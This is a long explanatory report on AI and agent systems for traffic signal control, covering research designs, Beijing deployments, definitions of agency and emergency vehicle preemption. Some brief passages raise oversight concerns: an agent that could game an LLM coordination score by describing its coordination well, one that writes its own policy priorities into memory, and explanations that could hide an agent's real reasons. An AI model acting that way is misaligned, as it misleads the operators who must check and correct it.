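Shi adds the check that Virtual Traffic Police lacks. A conventional controller forecasts traffic for the next 60 seconds and proposes extending the current green or switching. The system calls the language model only when queues or waiting times have jumped, or when the two best phases have almost the same score. The model receives the queues, the forecast and the legal limits, and returns a recommendation, a duration and an explanation in a fixed format.

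Ordinary code then checks the recommendation against the limits, including a minimum green of 10 seconds and a maximum of 45. If the model recommends 60 seconds, the code cuts the green to 45. If the answer doesn't follow the format, the code discards it and uses the controller's own choice. If the language model fails, the junction therefore still has conventional control, which seems sensible. But these checks, like the limits in the roadside controller, don't test whether a green is useful. Shi describes the published results as illustrative and says they should be replaced with real simulation outputs, so there is no evidence yet of how well the design performs.

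Jan and colleagues go further and remove the language model from the choice of signal timings. Their system uses a digital twin, a simulation of the road network updated with live sensor data. A perception agent extracts measures such as average waiting time. A risk agent estimates how likely congestion is to spread, and a simulation agent tests different timings in the twin and ranks them. A deterministic procedure, which always gives the same answer for the same inputs, then picks the timings. A governance agent checks them against regulations before an action agent sends them to the signals.

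The only component Jan and colleagues identify as a language model is the explanation agent, which explains the system's choices to operators. They keep it outside the control loop because its output can vary unpredictably. This seems to conflict with the paper's introduction, which lists "explainable LLM-based decision-making" as a contribution. Because the explanation agent describes choices made by other software, its explanations could be convincing but leave out the real reasons, and the paper does not test whether this happens.

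In Jan and colleagues' simulation, drivers waited 49 seconds on average under their system, compared with 54 under reinforcement learning and 60 under fixed-time control. These figures average three scenarios: light traffic, heavy traffic and a partly blocked road. The fixed-time controller was a weak baseline because it used the same 60-second cycle in all three. Jan and colleagues state that their system's advantage was largest on the blocked road, but they publish only the averages, without error ranges. They also say the twin found new routes as well as new timings, so some of the gain may have come from diverting drivers.

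### Writing the plan

The agent in TrafficClaw has the widest powers of the four. It can change signal timings, motorway speed limits, the signals that hold cars on slip roads, bus and subway timetables, and the assignment of taxis to passengers. Its language model is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small Alibaba model that Lai and colleagues trained further.

In each session, the agent plans half an hour of traffic in at most 20 turns. To coordinate signals and buses, for example, it starts by outlining a strategy and looking up the functions available for each system. It then writes and runs a short program that adds up the queues on each approach and sorts the junctions into busy and quiet. A second program sets new green times and bus timetables, and the simulator runs the result automatically. The agent reads the outcome and either revises the plan or finishes.

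In what Lai and colleagues call executable reasoning, the model writes its analysis as code, and the numbers come from running that code. This lets the agent build an analysis for a problem its designers did not foresee, but safeguards can end up in the same code. In one published example, a ten-second minimum green time is a line in a program the agent wrote. On a real street, the roadside controller would have to enforce that limit from a setting the agent couldn't edit.

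The agent also has a memory. After each session, it reviews what happened and keeps up to ten one-sentence lessons for later ones. Many are practical, such as the finding that changes of 5–10% worked better than large ones. Others set priorities, such as accepting a reward 1–2% lower if a measure like passenger waiting time improves significantly, or making waiting time the main objective for public transport, ahead of fuel. A transport authority would normally regard these as policy choices, but here the agent wrote them into its memory itself and uses them in later sessions as lessons from experience.

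Lai and colleagues first trained the model to imitate sessions in which a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, had beaten standard methods on overall travel time. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a reward based on travel time, the number of vehicles served and the improvement over a standard method, plus a score for coordination.

On traffic signals alone, all this work brought no clear gain. Average travel time in Manhattan was 482.97 seconds with the agent and 481.80 with Webster's formula. Based on three runs, the agent's figure has an uncertainty of 3.74 seconds either way, so the result is a tie. In Queens, travel took slightly longer with the agent. In Brooklyn, which Lai and colleagues had kept out of the training, travel times were about 2% shorter with the agent than with the formula. CoLight, the reinforcement-learning method from the previous section, led to longer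 travel times than the formula in all three places.

The agent did much better elsewhere. Manhattan's simulated taxis completed 1,149 trips, compared with 590 when each taxi simply went to the nearest passenger. Subway passengers waited 221 seconds instead of 603, although the agent had not been trained on subway scheduling. Some results were worse. Buses in Queens, for example, used 23% more fuel than under the standard timetable.

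Lai and colleagues also tested whether the agent performed better when it controlled two systems together. The table shows the average travel time, in seconds, of all vehicles in Manhattan over 12 simulated hours.

| Systems controlled | Standard methods | Agent, each system separately | Agent, both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses and signals | 486.65 | 465.95 | 459.87 |
| Motorway speed limits and signals | 462.73 | 459.71 | 451.85 |
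| Motorway speed limits and slip roads | 512.97 | 505.04 | 504.62 |

Joint control mattered most for motorways and signals, where it accounts for about 8 of the 11 seconds saved. For buses and signals, the agent saved 21 of the 27 seconds by handling each system separately, and the other 6 are barely more than the uncertainty of about 5 seconds in that result. For slip roads, joint control added almost nothing.

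Of the four designs, only TrafficClaw has published response times. On a single graphics processor, it takes about 10 seconds for each reasoning episode and 114 seconds for each rollout, or complete trial run. That is fast enough for a plan that covers half an hour, but far too slow to choose the next signal phase. If a crash happens just after the agent finishes a plan, the signals may not adapt until the next plan unless a faster controller adjusts them in the meantime.

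### Agents on Beijing's streets

Beijing put two systems on real streets in 2026. According to press accounts, which contain far less technical detail than the research papers, the software changes the traffic lights.

The larger deployment is in Chaoyang district, where signal-control agents have gone into use at 62 junctions since June, mostly along Chaoyang Road and in the Wangjing area. The main account is *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026), a report in the Beijing Daily (北京日报). The supplier, Qianfang Technology, told the newspaper that the system has five agents, for coordination, diagnosis, optimisation, control and evaluation.

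The diagnosis agent scans the network around the clock for more than 30 kinds of event, such as congestion or a queue spilling back into another junction, and analyses their causes. The optimisation agent generates new timings, and the control agent sends them to the junctions. If many cars remain when a green light ends, the system can hold traffic upstream, as described in the first section, by making the signals there release it in smaller batches. The article does not explain what the coordination and evaluation agents do.

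The agents inspect the network every 15 to 20 minutes. Traffic police used to go through reports junction by junction, and at rush hour they watched the worst spots and changed the lights by hand when necessary. An inspection may not lead to a new plan, and the article doesn't report how often it does. The frequency matters because each change of plan disrupts traffic for a while.

Average delay at the main junctions fell by 15% to 30%. Stops on the main road fell by 25.2% after the system began to issue green waves, which are signal offsets that let drivers meet several greens in a row. The headline claim that stops at red lights on Chaoyang Road have halved applies only to off-peak trips. A driver who travels the full length of the road and back passes 58 signals and now stops seven or eight times instead of 18 or 19. Green waves work best off-peak because queues clear in every cycle and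 don't block arriving cars. The newspaper doesn't give dates for the comparison or say which hours the 25.2% covers.

The second deployment covers 19 junctions in Haidian district. According to 北京日报's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), cameras and other sensors feed a 3D model of each junction and the vehicles in it. A "large model" analyses flows, queues and congestion, and can generate about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds. When a junction is congested, the system lengthens the green light by 1 to 15 seconds. The newspaper doesn't report whether the 200 plans cover one junction or all 19, or how the system chooses between them.

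An extension of up to 15 seconds is larger than SCOOT's usual steps and can stop a queue from growing, as 14 more seconds of green would have done in the first section's example. At 13 of the junctions, in the Sidaokou area, speeds rose by about 21% and the congestion index fell by about 19%. Neither figure measures pedestrians' waiting times. The article contrasts the system with fixed timings that stay the same all day, which are the weakest baseline.

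It is unclear whether either deployment uses a language model. The Chaoyang article mentions only agents, and conventional software could do everything it describes. For Haidian, 京报网's *北京红绿灯用上AI大模型！试点区域通行体验明显改善* (2026), an article from the Beijing Daily's website, calls Sidaokou the city's first use of a large AI model for signal control but doesn't specify the type. The Chinese term for "large model" (大模型) often refers to language models but can also mean other large neural networks, such as those that interpret video. Zhao Tianmi, an official at the district's Zhongguancun Science City, mentioned 3D modelling, digital twins and AI algorithms. In October, 人民日报's *人工智能让红绿灯更聪明* (2026), a column in the People's Daily, still described Beijing's AI signal control as a pilot.

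### Who checks the agents' work?

Chaoyang's evaluation agent is part of the system it evaluates. This helps because software that measures each plan's effect can quickly reverse a bad one. But the evaluation and optimisation agents may rely on the same faulty data. Suppose a camera can see only the first 15 cars of a queue of 40. The optimisation agent will treat the queue as short, and an evaluation agent using the same camera will rate the plan a success. The Beijing Daily does not report what data the evaluation agent uses, or whether the published improvements came from it.

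The research designs also use language models to check language models' work. In Virtual Traffic Police, a language model both generates the answers and verifies them, so a misunderstanding about a lane's capacity may pass unnoticed. In TrafficClaw's training, a language model reads the record of the session and gives it up to ten points for coordination, so an agent could learn to earn points by describing its coordination well. There is some evidence that the score helps. When Lai and colleagues removed the score, average travel time with motorways and signals, which the simulator measures independently, rose from 451.85 seconds to 463.40.

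None of the press reports on the two deployments cites a technical document or describes a person approving new timings before they reach the lights. Qianfang describes a closed loop in which one agent generates a plan automatically and another carries it out. Staff may still be able to step in, and Chaoyang introduced the system under the guidance of Beijing's traffic authorities. *“AI交警”上岗，提升通行效率也是治堵良策* (2026), a commentary in the Beijing News (新京报), argued that the city needs a plan for people to take over if equipment fails, the network goes down or the weather is extreme, but did not report whether Chaoyang has one.

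## Does such a system count as an agent?

Whether a traffic control system counts as an agent depends on the definition. The loosest definition includes vehicle-actuated signals, which cities have used for decades. Another would exclude a platform that retimes a whole district if it contained no language model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024. The same traffic signal counts as an agent under some of them but not others.

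### What the definitions require

Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook on artificial intelligence defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies because it measures a room's temperature and switches the heating on or off. So does a vehicle-actuated signal, whose sensor is the loop in the road and whose effectors are the lamps. A fixed-time signal doesn't qualify because it has no sensor for traffic. Almost every other controller in the previous sections does, so this definition doesn't distinguish the newest systems from those of the 1970s.

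Wooldridge (1999) adds that an agent is capable of autonomous action to meet its design objectives. Those objectives can come from the designer, so a signal doesn't need goals of its own. The thermostat and the actuated signal still qualify if "autonomous" means working without step-by-step instructions from a person, but probably not if it means deciding what to do, since an engineer fixed all their responses beforehand. Franklin and Graesser (1997) require an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda". Read literally, this would exclude every signal system, because a traffic signal has only the road authority's agenda.

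Shavit and colleagues (2023) count systems as agentic only if their actions consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, "without their behavior having been specified in advance". This excludes the actuated signal, because an engineer who knows its minimum green, gap and maximum green times can work out on paper what it will do for any sequence of cars. A reinforcement-learning controller seems to qualify, because the engineer specifies only the reward and training produces the rule for changing the lights.

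Max-pressure control is harder to classify. Nobody decides in advance which phase will be green at 8:15, but the formula determines it once the queues are known. This counts as behaviour specified in advance if the phrase refers to the procedure, but not if it refers to the individual choices. The same doubt applies to a trained controller, whose policy may be just as fixed once training ends. In practice, an engineer can see from the max-pressure formula why east–west got the green, but can't see this from a neural network's weights.

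One controller in San Anselmo, California, is a borderline case. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026), it simulates the traffic around its junction up to ten times a second and picks the best timing from a set of allowable signal plans. The plans limit what the controller can do, but they don't determine when it will use each one.

Masterman and colleagues (2024) define AI agents as "language model-powered entities" that plan and act over several rounds, and Dulko takes a similar view. This approach is flawed because it classifies a system by one of its components. If an engineer replaced the language model with a different kind of planner that made identical decisions, the system would no longer count as an agent, even though it would control traffic in the same way.

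### Why a thermostat may fall short

A stricter test comes from Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory written mainly with personal AI assistants in mind. To count as an agent, a system must have five elements, each at least in part:

- Perception supplies a picture of the current situation.
- Intent is what the system is committed to bringing about or preserving.
- "Affective-conative inference" weighs what matters now, and why, given those commitments and the situation of the people the system serves.
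- Constraint sets what the system may do.
- Feedback revises the other four in the light of results.

A system that lacks any one of these is not an agent, however capable it is.

A thermostat has a sensor and a target, and it corrects the temperature when the room gets too cold. It lacks the third element because it has only one target and so has nothing to weigh. If someone leaves a window open, it keeps heating the room and cannot weigh the warmth against the fuel used. Ferreira argues that feedback control explains how a machine pursues a target that is already active, but not how it would choose among several targets or decide whether to act, ask or wait. Ferreira calls this choice the activation problem. A system doesn't have to solve it to meet the minimum, so an assistant that acts only on request can still be an agent.

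The actuated signal fails the test for agency for the same reason as the thermostat. Without preemption equipment, it extends the green for an ambulance crossing the detector loop just as it would for a delivery van. A platform like the one in Beijing's Chaoyang district comes much closer to passing, because its software has to determine which of many kinds of events need new signal timings.

Reinforcement-learning controllers are harder to classify. If the reward penalises both long queues and long individual waits, the controller trades one off against the other at every decision, but a designer set the weights before training. One could argue that either the controller or the designer weighs what matters. Ferreira's condition that each element be present "at least in part" seems to allow either answer. The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, so it has no evidence that two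 engineers applying the test would classify the same controller the same way.

### Four scales instead of one line

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat agency as a matter of degree. They score a system from 0 to 5 on four dimensions:

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as its principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Automates one task; the principal directly oversees the rest | Small effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One task |
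| 2 | Automates several tasks; the principal must be ready to take over at any time | Small effects through people, or moderate ones in a simulation | One goal that takes a complex sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input for critical decisions | Small physical effects, moderate ones through people, or extensive ones in a simulation | Splits a goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Several different domains |
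| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Moderate physical effects, or extensive ones through people | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Extensive control of a physical environment | Also sets its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

The principal is the person or group that directs the system. Efficacy depends on how much a system can change its environment and how consequential that environment is. The same degree of influence scores one point higher if it works through people than in a simulation, and two points higher if it reaches the physical world directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not count a system as an agent if it scores zero because it has no goal or no influence on its environment.

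They profile four AI systems, including a Waymo self-driving car, but no traffic signals. In the next table, only the Waymo scores come from their paper. The other scores come from applying their scales to the kinds of traffic system in the previous sections, assuming each one runs on real streets. Another assessor could reasonably differ by a point in several places.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
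|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time signal | 0: repeats the greens an engineer set | 3: works real lights at one junction | 0: follows a plan but pursues no goal | 1: one task |
| Vehicle-actuated signal | 1: automates the extending and ending of greens | 3: works real lights at one junction | 1: serves detected cars directly | 1: one task |
| Reinforcement-learning controller | 3: chooses every phase; staff handle faults and incidents | 3: works real lights at one junction | 2: one goal, pursued through a sequence of choices | 1: one task |
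| Language-model adviser | 2: does several tasks, but an operator must stay engaged | 2: affects traffic only if the operator acts | 3: splits an incident into smaller problems | 2: handles many kinds of traffic incident |
| Multi-agent city platform | 4: finds problems and retimes signals alone in normal conditions | 4: affects many junctions for long periods | 3: has several subgoals, which its designers separated | 2: several related traffic tasks |
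| Waymo car | 4: drives without human control but may ask for help in unusual cases | 4: acts physically, with effects that are hard to reverse | 4: balances safety, speed and comfort | 2: driving and navigation |

The reinforcement-learning controller's autonomy score follows the paper's treatment of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it chooses its own moves while people start the games and deal with technical problems. A traffic controller that runs only in a simulator would drop to 1 on efficacy and match AlphaGo's scores on all four scales.

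Efficacy is the most debatable column. A red light stops traffic only if drivers see it and obey. On a strict reading, signals act through people rather than physically, and every traffic system that works the lights directly would lose a point. But drivers don't review a signal before obeying it the way an operator might review an adviser's suggestion. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give controllers of critical infrastructure as an example of level 5, which suggests they would treat a signal's effects as physical.

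The adviser's scores depend on what it is connected to. In Shi's design, ordinary code checks the language model's recommendation and then applies it without waiting for an operator. If the adviser's model were connected to a real junction in that way, its score would rise from 2 to 3 on efficacy, and probably on autonomy too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note more generally that a model's profile can change greatly with its tools and surroundings.

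The city platform scores within a point of the Waymo car. Both retain some human oversight, affect the physical world and handle a group of related tasks. The car scores higher on goal complexity because it balances competing aims as it drives. In Chaoyang, the supplier divided the work among several agents, and press accounts don't describe the platform balancing aims such as shorter waits for pedestrians and shorter delays for drivers. A platform that did so would score 4 on goal complexity. If police officers had to approve each new plan, the city platform's autonomy score would fall to 3.

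The car and the signal platform have equal efficacy scores but pose very different dangers. A car that misjudges a gap can hit someone within a second. Roadside equipment guards against conflicting greens, so a signal platform is more likely to fail by causing congestion that delays thousands of people, perhaps including an ambulance crew. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy scores as rough initial guidance and suggest that assessors might add speed, scale and reversibility.

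A system with a low autonomy score may also go unsupervised. A fixed-time signal, for example, scores 0 but may run for months before an engineer looks at its plan again.

### Maricopa County and Alexandria

Dulko says the AI systems in both of the briefing's traffic examples act "by modifying signal timing or coordination strategies". Official records support this for Maricopa County, Arizona, but not for Alexandria, Virginia.

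The Maricopa pilot uses camera data and an AI optimisation model to adjust signal timings to current traffic, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Capital Cost of an AI-Driven Adaptive Signal Control* (2026). That makes it an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition and probably under Wooldridge's. The Department's summary doesn't explain how the model selects timings, so it's unclear whether the pilot meets Shavit and colleagues' condition.

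The evidence from the pilot is also very limited. The projected county-wide benefits cover 170 junctions over a year but are based on one week at one junction. The vendor estimated the cost at $115,810 per junction for equipment and installation, plus $10,050 a year to run it.

Maricopa County also had signals that responded to traffic well before anyone described them as agents. Between February 2018 and April 2019, the county and its partners started adaptive control at 51 signals in four areas along Bell Road, a congested route through several cities. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Application of Adaptive Signal Control Technology in Arizona* (2021) calls this "adaptive signal control technology". Those systems measured traffic and changed the lights in response, which is most of what Dulko describes the newer pilot doing.

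The briefing's link for Alexandria leads to a project that observes traffic but is not described as changing signals. The City of Alexandria's *AI Road Safety and Traffic Counts*, last updated in February 2024, describes a trial of two devices that help staff understand road conditions. One analyses up to six of the city's existing video streams at a time, sorts road users into types such as cyclists and trucks, and tracks their paths through the junction. The other monitors a single junction, East Braddock Road and North West Street. The software can count cars in each lane, measure how long stopped traffic blocks a junction, and flag moments when a vehicle comes dangerously close to a pedestrian or cyclist.

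This system would score 0 on efficacy, so it isn't an agent on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's account. It fails even Russell and Norvig's very loose test, unless sending a count to someone's screen qualifies as acting on the environment.

In a separate Alexandria project, cameras will measure queues and a central computer will adjust signal timings, initially along Duke Street and Van Dorn Street. Construction began in summer 2025, and the city expects to complete this phase in spring 2027. In November 2026, most of the city's signals still followed schedules based on the time of day, according to the City of Alexandria's *Adaptive Signal Control*. The city's *Intelligent Safety Systems* mentions artificial intelligence only as a possibility for the second phase. Dulko's briefing describes the existing monitoring software and the planned control software as if they were one working system.

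### Does the label matter?

Dulko argues that agentic systems bring risks beyond those of software that only analyses data or generates text. Because they can start actions themselves and coordinate across systems, their errors can spread faster and further. If a camera miscounts traffic, an engineer reading the report may question it before changing anything, but an agent that relies on the same camera could retime twenty junctions before anyone sees the count. On this view, if a system counts as an agent, the public agency using it must decide in advance which actions need human review, how staff can override the system, and which decisions people will keep.

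Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose that oversight should increase with autonomy. A system at level 1 may need only periodic review, while one at level 4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. Regulators who ignore such differences may burden simple systems with unnecessary rules or leave powerful ones without enough supervision.

The opposing view is that a traffic agency should consider what a system has authority to change and how much harm it could do. The efficacy column supports this, since the fixed-time signal, the actuated signal and the reinforcement-learning controller all score 3 even though their software is very different. On the Scottsdale part of Bell Road, weekday travel time rose 43% with an adaptive system that nobody called an agent.

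A very simple program can also be more dangerous than a sophisticated one. A ten-line script that changes the minimum green time at every junction in a district at set times of day isn't an agent under any of the definitions above, because it senses nothing and follows fixed instructions. But if someone types 2 seconds instead of 12, drivers across the district get green lights too short to react to safely. A language model that can only suggest timings to an operator meets several of the definitions, yet the operator can reject a bad suggestion. Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner with the power to shut it down, but a road authority needs such an owner for the script as well.

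The way software makes choices matters alongside its authority and potential for harm. It affects how much a review can find out, even if it doesn't determine how much damage a mistake would do. Two controllers with identical permissions at the same junction may therefore need different checks. An engineer can read a fixed plan before it runs but has to test a trained controller in many traffic conditions, and the controller may still behave differently in one that nobody tried. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a similar problem with complex goals. People can check a simple task by comparing the result with the instruction, but they may struggle to judge a plan that involves long-term effects and trade-offs between competing values.

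Whether a system is called an "agent" matters less to a road authority than which settings it can change, at how many junctions, how quickly staff can reverse a change, and whether engineers can predict what it will do. The label may still prompt officials to ask about these details. But if the label brought extra legal duties, a vendor could try to avoid them by selling the same product as "adaptive control". The EU AI Act reduces that incentive because it sorts systems mainly by risk.

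## How do these systems help ambulances and fire engines arrive sooner?

How soon an ambulance arrives depends on three decisions: how urgent the call is, which vehicle to send, and how to clear its route. Traffic signals help only with the route. *Facilitating Emergency Vehicle Passage in Congested Urban Areas* (Su, 2025) reports that New York's average response time for medical emergencies rose from 7.89 minutes in 2014 to 14.27 minutes in 2024. That is an increase of 81%, although the dissertation gives it as 72%, and its charts compare only July of each year. Su attributes more than half of the increase to longer travel times. Clearing the roads would solve only part of the problem, because the rest of the increase arose at other stages of the response.

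### Interrupting the signals

Engineers developed signal preemption for railway crossings and later extended it to emergency vehicles. National Academies' *Preferential Treatment*, a chapter of the *Signal Timing Manual*, divides the process into five steps:

1. Detection. The approaching vehicle sends a request. Many vehicles use an infrared emitter, which needs a clear line of sight to a receiver at the junction. GPS-based systems don't need one and can often send the request sooner.
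2. Choice of transition. The controller checks which phase is green and whether a higher-ranking request is active, then selects a way to reach the green that the vehicle needs.
3. Transition. The controller ends the conflicting phases. It can cut their greens short, though the minimum should be at least two seconds, and drivers still get the full yellow and all-red.
4. Dwell. The controller holds the green until the vehicle passes a second detector or a time limit expires. Movements that don't conflict with the vehicle's path can continue.
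5. Recovery. The controller can first serve the phases that lost time, then returns to normal. Getting back in step with neighbouring junctions takes one to five cycles.

With a 90-second cycle, five cycles last seven and a half minutes. In a 2024 factsheet, FHWA cites more reassuring research from Virginia, where preemption lasted 25 seconds on average and side streets usually recovered within one cycle. The disruption is worse if another request arrives before the signals have recovered.

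Signal priority is a milder alternative that keeps the junction coordinated with its neighbours. If a vehicle will arrive six seconds after its green is due to end, the controller can extend the green by six seconds. If the vehicle will arrive during red, the controller can shorten the other phases, but not below their normal minimum green and pedestrian crossing times. Cities mostly use priority for buses, and some use it for emergency vehicles to limit disruption.

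Many places give preemption only to fire engines. The National Academies chapter explains that frequent requests would disrupt traffic too much, and ambulances and police cars can get around other vehicles more easily. This policy is controversial. In one Virginia city that chose it, ambulance officials argued that the same technology should speed up responses to critical patients and reduce the risk of crashes, according to FireRescue1's *Va. city rolls out green-light technology for fire trucks, not ambulances* (2026).

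Cities could compromise by giving ambulances preemption only for the most urgent calls. Older equipment makes this difficult because the emitter communicates directly with the receiver, and the junction gets no information about why the vehicle is travelling. FHWA describes a newer arrangement in which dispatch software identifies vehicles on high-priority calls to the central traffic management system, which tracks them by GPS and sends the preemption requests itself.

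Much of the evidence from real streets is old. FHWA's factsheet cites a 1978 evaluation of six junctions in Denver, where response times fell by 14% to 23%, and a 1977 study in St. Paul, Minnesota, where emergency-vehicle crashes fell by 71%. In Plano, Texas, the fire department had seven crashes at signalised junctions between 1981 and 1983, and four in more than 20 years after it introduced preemption. These crash counts are small, however, and much else about vehicles and roads changed over that time.

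### Clearing the queue in time

Suppose an ambulance is approaching the crossroads from the first section along the main road, where 28 cars are waiting and have no room to pull aside. The side road has green, and pedestrians who have just started to cross the main road need 18 seconds to finish. After that come 4 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red. By the rule of thumb in the first section, the queue then needs 3 + 2 × 28 = 59 seconds to clear, so the ambulance has to send its request

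18 + 6 + 59 = 83 seconds

before it reaches the junction. At 15 metres a second, it would be more than 1.2 kilometres away. A conventional system often places the request about 1,000 feet (305 metres) from the junction, which gives only 20 seconds' notice.

Shortening the pedestrian clearance would save a few seconds, but slower walkers might still be in the road when the ambulance arrives. Under Arizona's rule, engineers should typically not change this time (ADOT, 2021). They may shorten it if it would otherwise obstruct emergency vehicles, but a senior state engineer has to approve the new time.

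*Emergency Vehicle Preemption Strategies using Machine Learning to Optimize Traffic Operations* (Roy, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse problem with fixed detection points. If the queue extends past the detector, the emergency vehicle gets stuck before it can request a green light. Requesting one very early avoids this but keeps cross traffic waiting longer than necessary, and the vehicle may be delayed or turn onto another street before it reaches the intersection.

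Their solution is to learn the latest moment when a request still gives the vehicle its best travel time. They simulated evening rush hour on a 6.2-mile road in Georgia, with preemption at eight consecutive junctions. In each run, a search procedure tried earlier and later requests until an earlier request no longer shortened the trip. They repeated this for 32 arrival times across the 160-second signal cycle, with five random traffic variations for each. They then trained a model for each junction to recognise the right moment from signal states, ordinary detector counts and the vehicle's position.

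In simulation, the emergency vehicle's travel time was close to the best possible, with little effect on conflicting traffic. If the model has not triggered a green request by the time the vehicle is 1,000 feet away, the system sends the conventional request as a fallback. A bad prediction can delay other drivers, but it shouldn't leave the crew worse off than they are today.

### Conflicting, mistaken and forged requests

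When two emergency vehicles approach the same junction from different directions, the controller first serves the request whose type ranks higher in its settings. Trains outrank emergency vehicles because a train can't stop in time. If two requests have the same rank, the controller serves the one that arrived first. Suppose a fire engine and an ambulance of equal rank are both ten seconds away and the fire engine's request arrives first. If the fire engine's preemption lasts 25 seconds and the changeover takes 6, the ambulance gets a green light after 31 seconds, having waited at the junction for 21.

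This rule takes no account of urgency. The fire engine could be on its way to a false alarm and the ambulance to a cardiac arrest. A central system linked to dispatch could rank the two calls, but someone would have to decide in advance how a house fire compares with a heart attack. Crews also need to keep checking the lights, because a driver who is used to getting green may not expect a red.

Traffic signals sometimes receive preemption requests when there is no emergency. The National Academies chapter warns of "phantom" preemptions, in which a faulty detector registers a vehicle that isn't there. A controller that stores each request until it has served it can make this worse. Engineers can add a short delay to filter out brief false detections, but this also delays the response to real emergency vehicles. According to US DOT, technicians in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Plano had to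 build custom power cut-offs for some vehicles' emitters, presumably so that parked vehicles would stop requesting green lights.

If a receiver accepts any signal of the right type, it can't distinguish a fire engine from an unauthorised transmitter, so someone with no right to preemption can send a forged request. Emitters can carry a unique identification number, and the National Academies chapter recommends logging who requested preemption, when and where. The logs let staff find misuse afterwards, but preventing it requires a receiver that checks the number before responding.

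A forged request should not create conflicting greens, because the roadside limits still apply, but it can delay hundreds of people or a real ambulance on the cross street. Sending all requests through a central system removes the need to rely on a flashing light, but it makes that system a more attractive target, since an intruder could request greens across a whole city.

### Learning the route and the signals together

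Holding lights green for an emergency vehicle, called preemption, can change which route is fastest, because it creates queues on other streets. Su, Zhong and colleagues therefore trained software to update the route while it clears the signals (*EMVLight*, 2022).

Before the vehicle leaves, the program calculates the driving time from every junction to the emergency. As traffic changes, each junction updates its own figure from those of its neighbours:

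time from here = the smallest value of (driving time to a neighbour + time from that neighbour)

Suppose going straight takes 60 seconds to the next junction and 200 from there, while turning right takes 40 and then 230. The totals are 260 and 270 seconds, so the vehicle should go straight. If the street ahead fills up and takes 80 seconds, the total for going straight rises to 280 and the vehicle should turn right. To avoid confusing the driver, the program updates its instruction only once per street.

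Each junction also has a reinforcement-learning controller, which picks a phase every five seconds. Its reward depends on where the emergency vehicle is:

| Junction | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| The one the vehicle is approaching | −1 |
| The next one on its route | −0.5 × pressure − 0.5 × fullness of the street between the two |
| All the others | −pressure |

The nearest junction receives a constant penalty until the vehicle has passed, so its controller learns to get the vehicle through quickly. The next junction has to prepare the street that the vehicle is about to enter. Its reward depends on how full that street is and on the junction's pressure, which is the average difference in how full the lanes entering and leaving the junction are. If the pressure is 0.2 and the street is 80% full, the reward is −0.5. Emptying the street to 30% improves the reward to −0.35, even if the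 pressure doubles to 0.4.

This preparation had a large effect in a simulation of part of Hangzhou, China, where the emergency vehicle's travel time rose by 60% when the researchers gave the next junction the same reward as all the others.

EMVLight reportedly cuts emergency vehicles' travel time by up to 42.6%. In a simulated Manhattan network of 48 junctions, the trip took 293 seconds with EMVLight and 501 with the best alternative, which combined preemption, regular route updates and the learned controller CoLight. That is a reduction of 41.6%, slightly below the reported maximum. In Hangzhou, the trip took 195 seconds instead of 320, a reduction of 39%.

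Much of this gain depends on how the simulator models drivers who pull aside. In the simulation, they always form a clear lane if the number of cars on the street is at or below a set limit, though not all real drivers react so predictably. Suppose a two-lane street normally holds 40 cars and has room for 8 more on the shoulder. Keeping one lane free leaves space for 40 + 8 − 20 = 28 cars. The emergency vehicle travels at full speed when there are up to 28 cars on the street, and at the speed of the traffic when there are more.

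In tests on an invented grid of 25 junctions, EMVLight was 8% to 14% faster than the best alternative when drivers had no room to pull aside, and 22% to 26% faster when some streets had that room.

The Hangzhou result is also implausible as a real journey. The chosen route was 6.0 kilometres long, so finishing it in 195 seconds would mean averaging 111 kilometres an hour through city junctions. The comparison may still show that EMVLight chooses better routes and signals, but it gives no good reason to expect the same percentage improvements on real streets.

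Other drivers seemed to benefit too. Average travel time for all vehicles in Manhattan was 782 seconds, compared with 855 under the best alternative, but that average leaves out vehicles that had not finished their trips. Each simulation had only one emergency vehicle, so the tests did not include conflicting requests.

*Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) describes a later system that lets dispatchers set the level of urgency. Its model learned from recorded simulations to associate patterns of signal changes with the total reward that followed. A dispatcher can ask for a higher or lower total, and the model chooses signals to match. On a grid of 16 junctions, emergency vehicles took 88.6 seconds on average, 37.7% less than with a fixed form of preemption.

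At the most urgent setting, the emergency vehicle took 72.4 seconds and other vehicles lost 16.8 seconds each. At the least urgent, it took 138.2 seconds and they lost 5.4 seconds each. The most urgent setting saves the crew 66 seconds but delays every other vehicle by about 11 seconds more, or roughly three hours in total for 1,000 vehicles. That seems well worth it for a cardiac arrest but not for a routine transfer. The simulator treats traffic as a flow and does not model lane changes or drivers' reactions to sirens, so the exact trade-off would differ on a real road.

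In a street trial that Detroit began in September 2026, fire vehicles and ambulances communicate with traffic signals before they reach the junction (CBS News, *Pilot program launched in Detroit to help first responders get through traffic*). Ulcinaite (2026) reports in *When seconds count* that the technology could change the lights ahead of fire engines, which is called preemption. The trial is too new to show how much time this saves.

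### The nearest ambulance or the next caller

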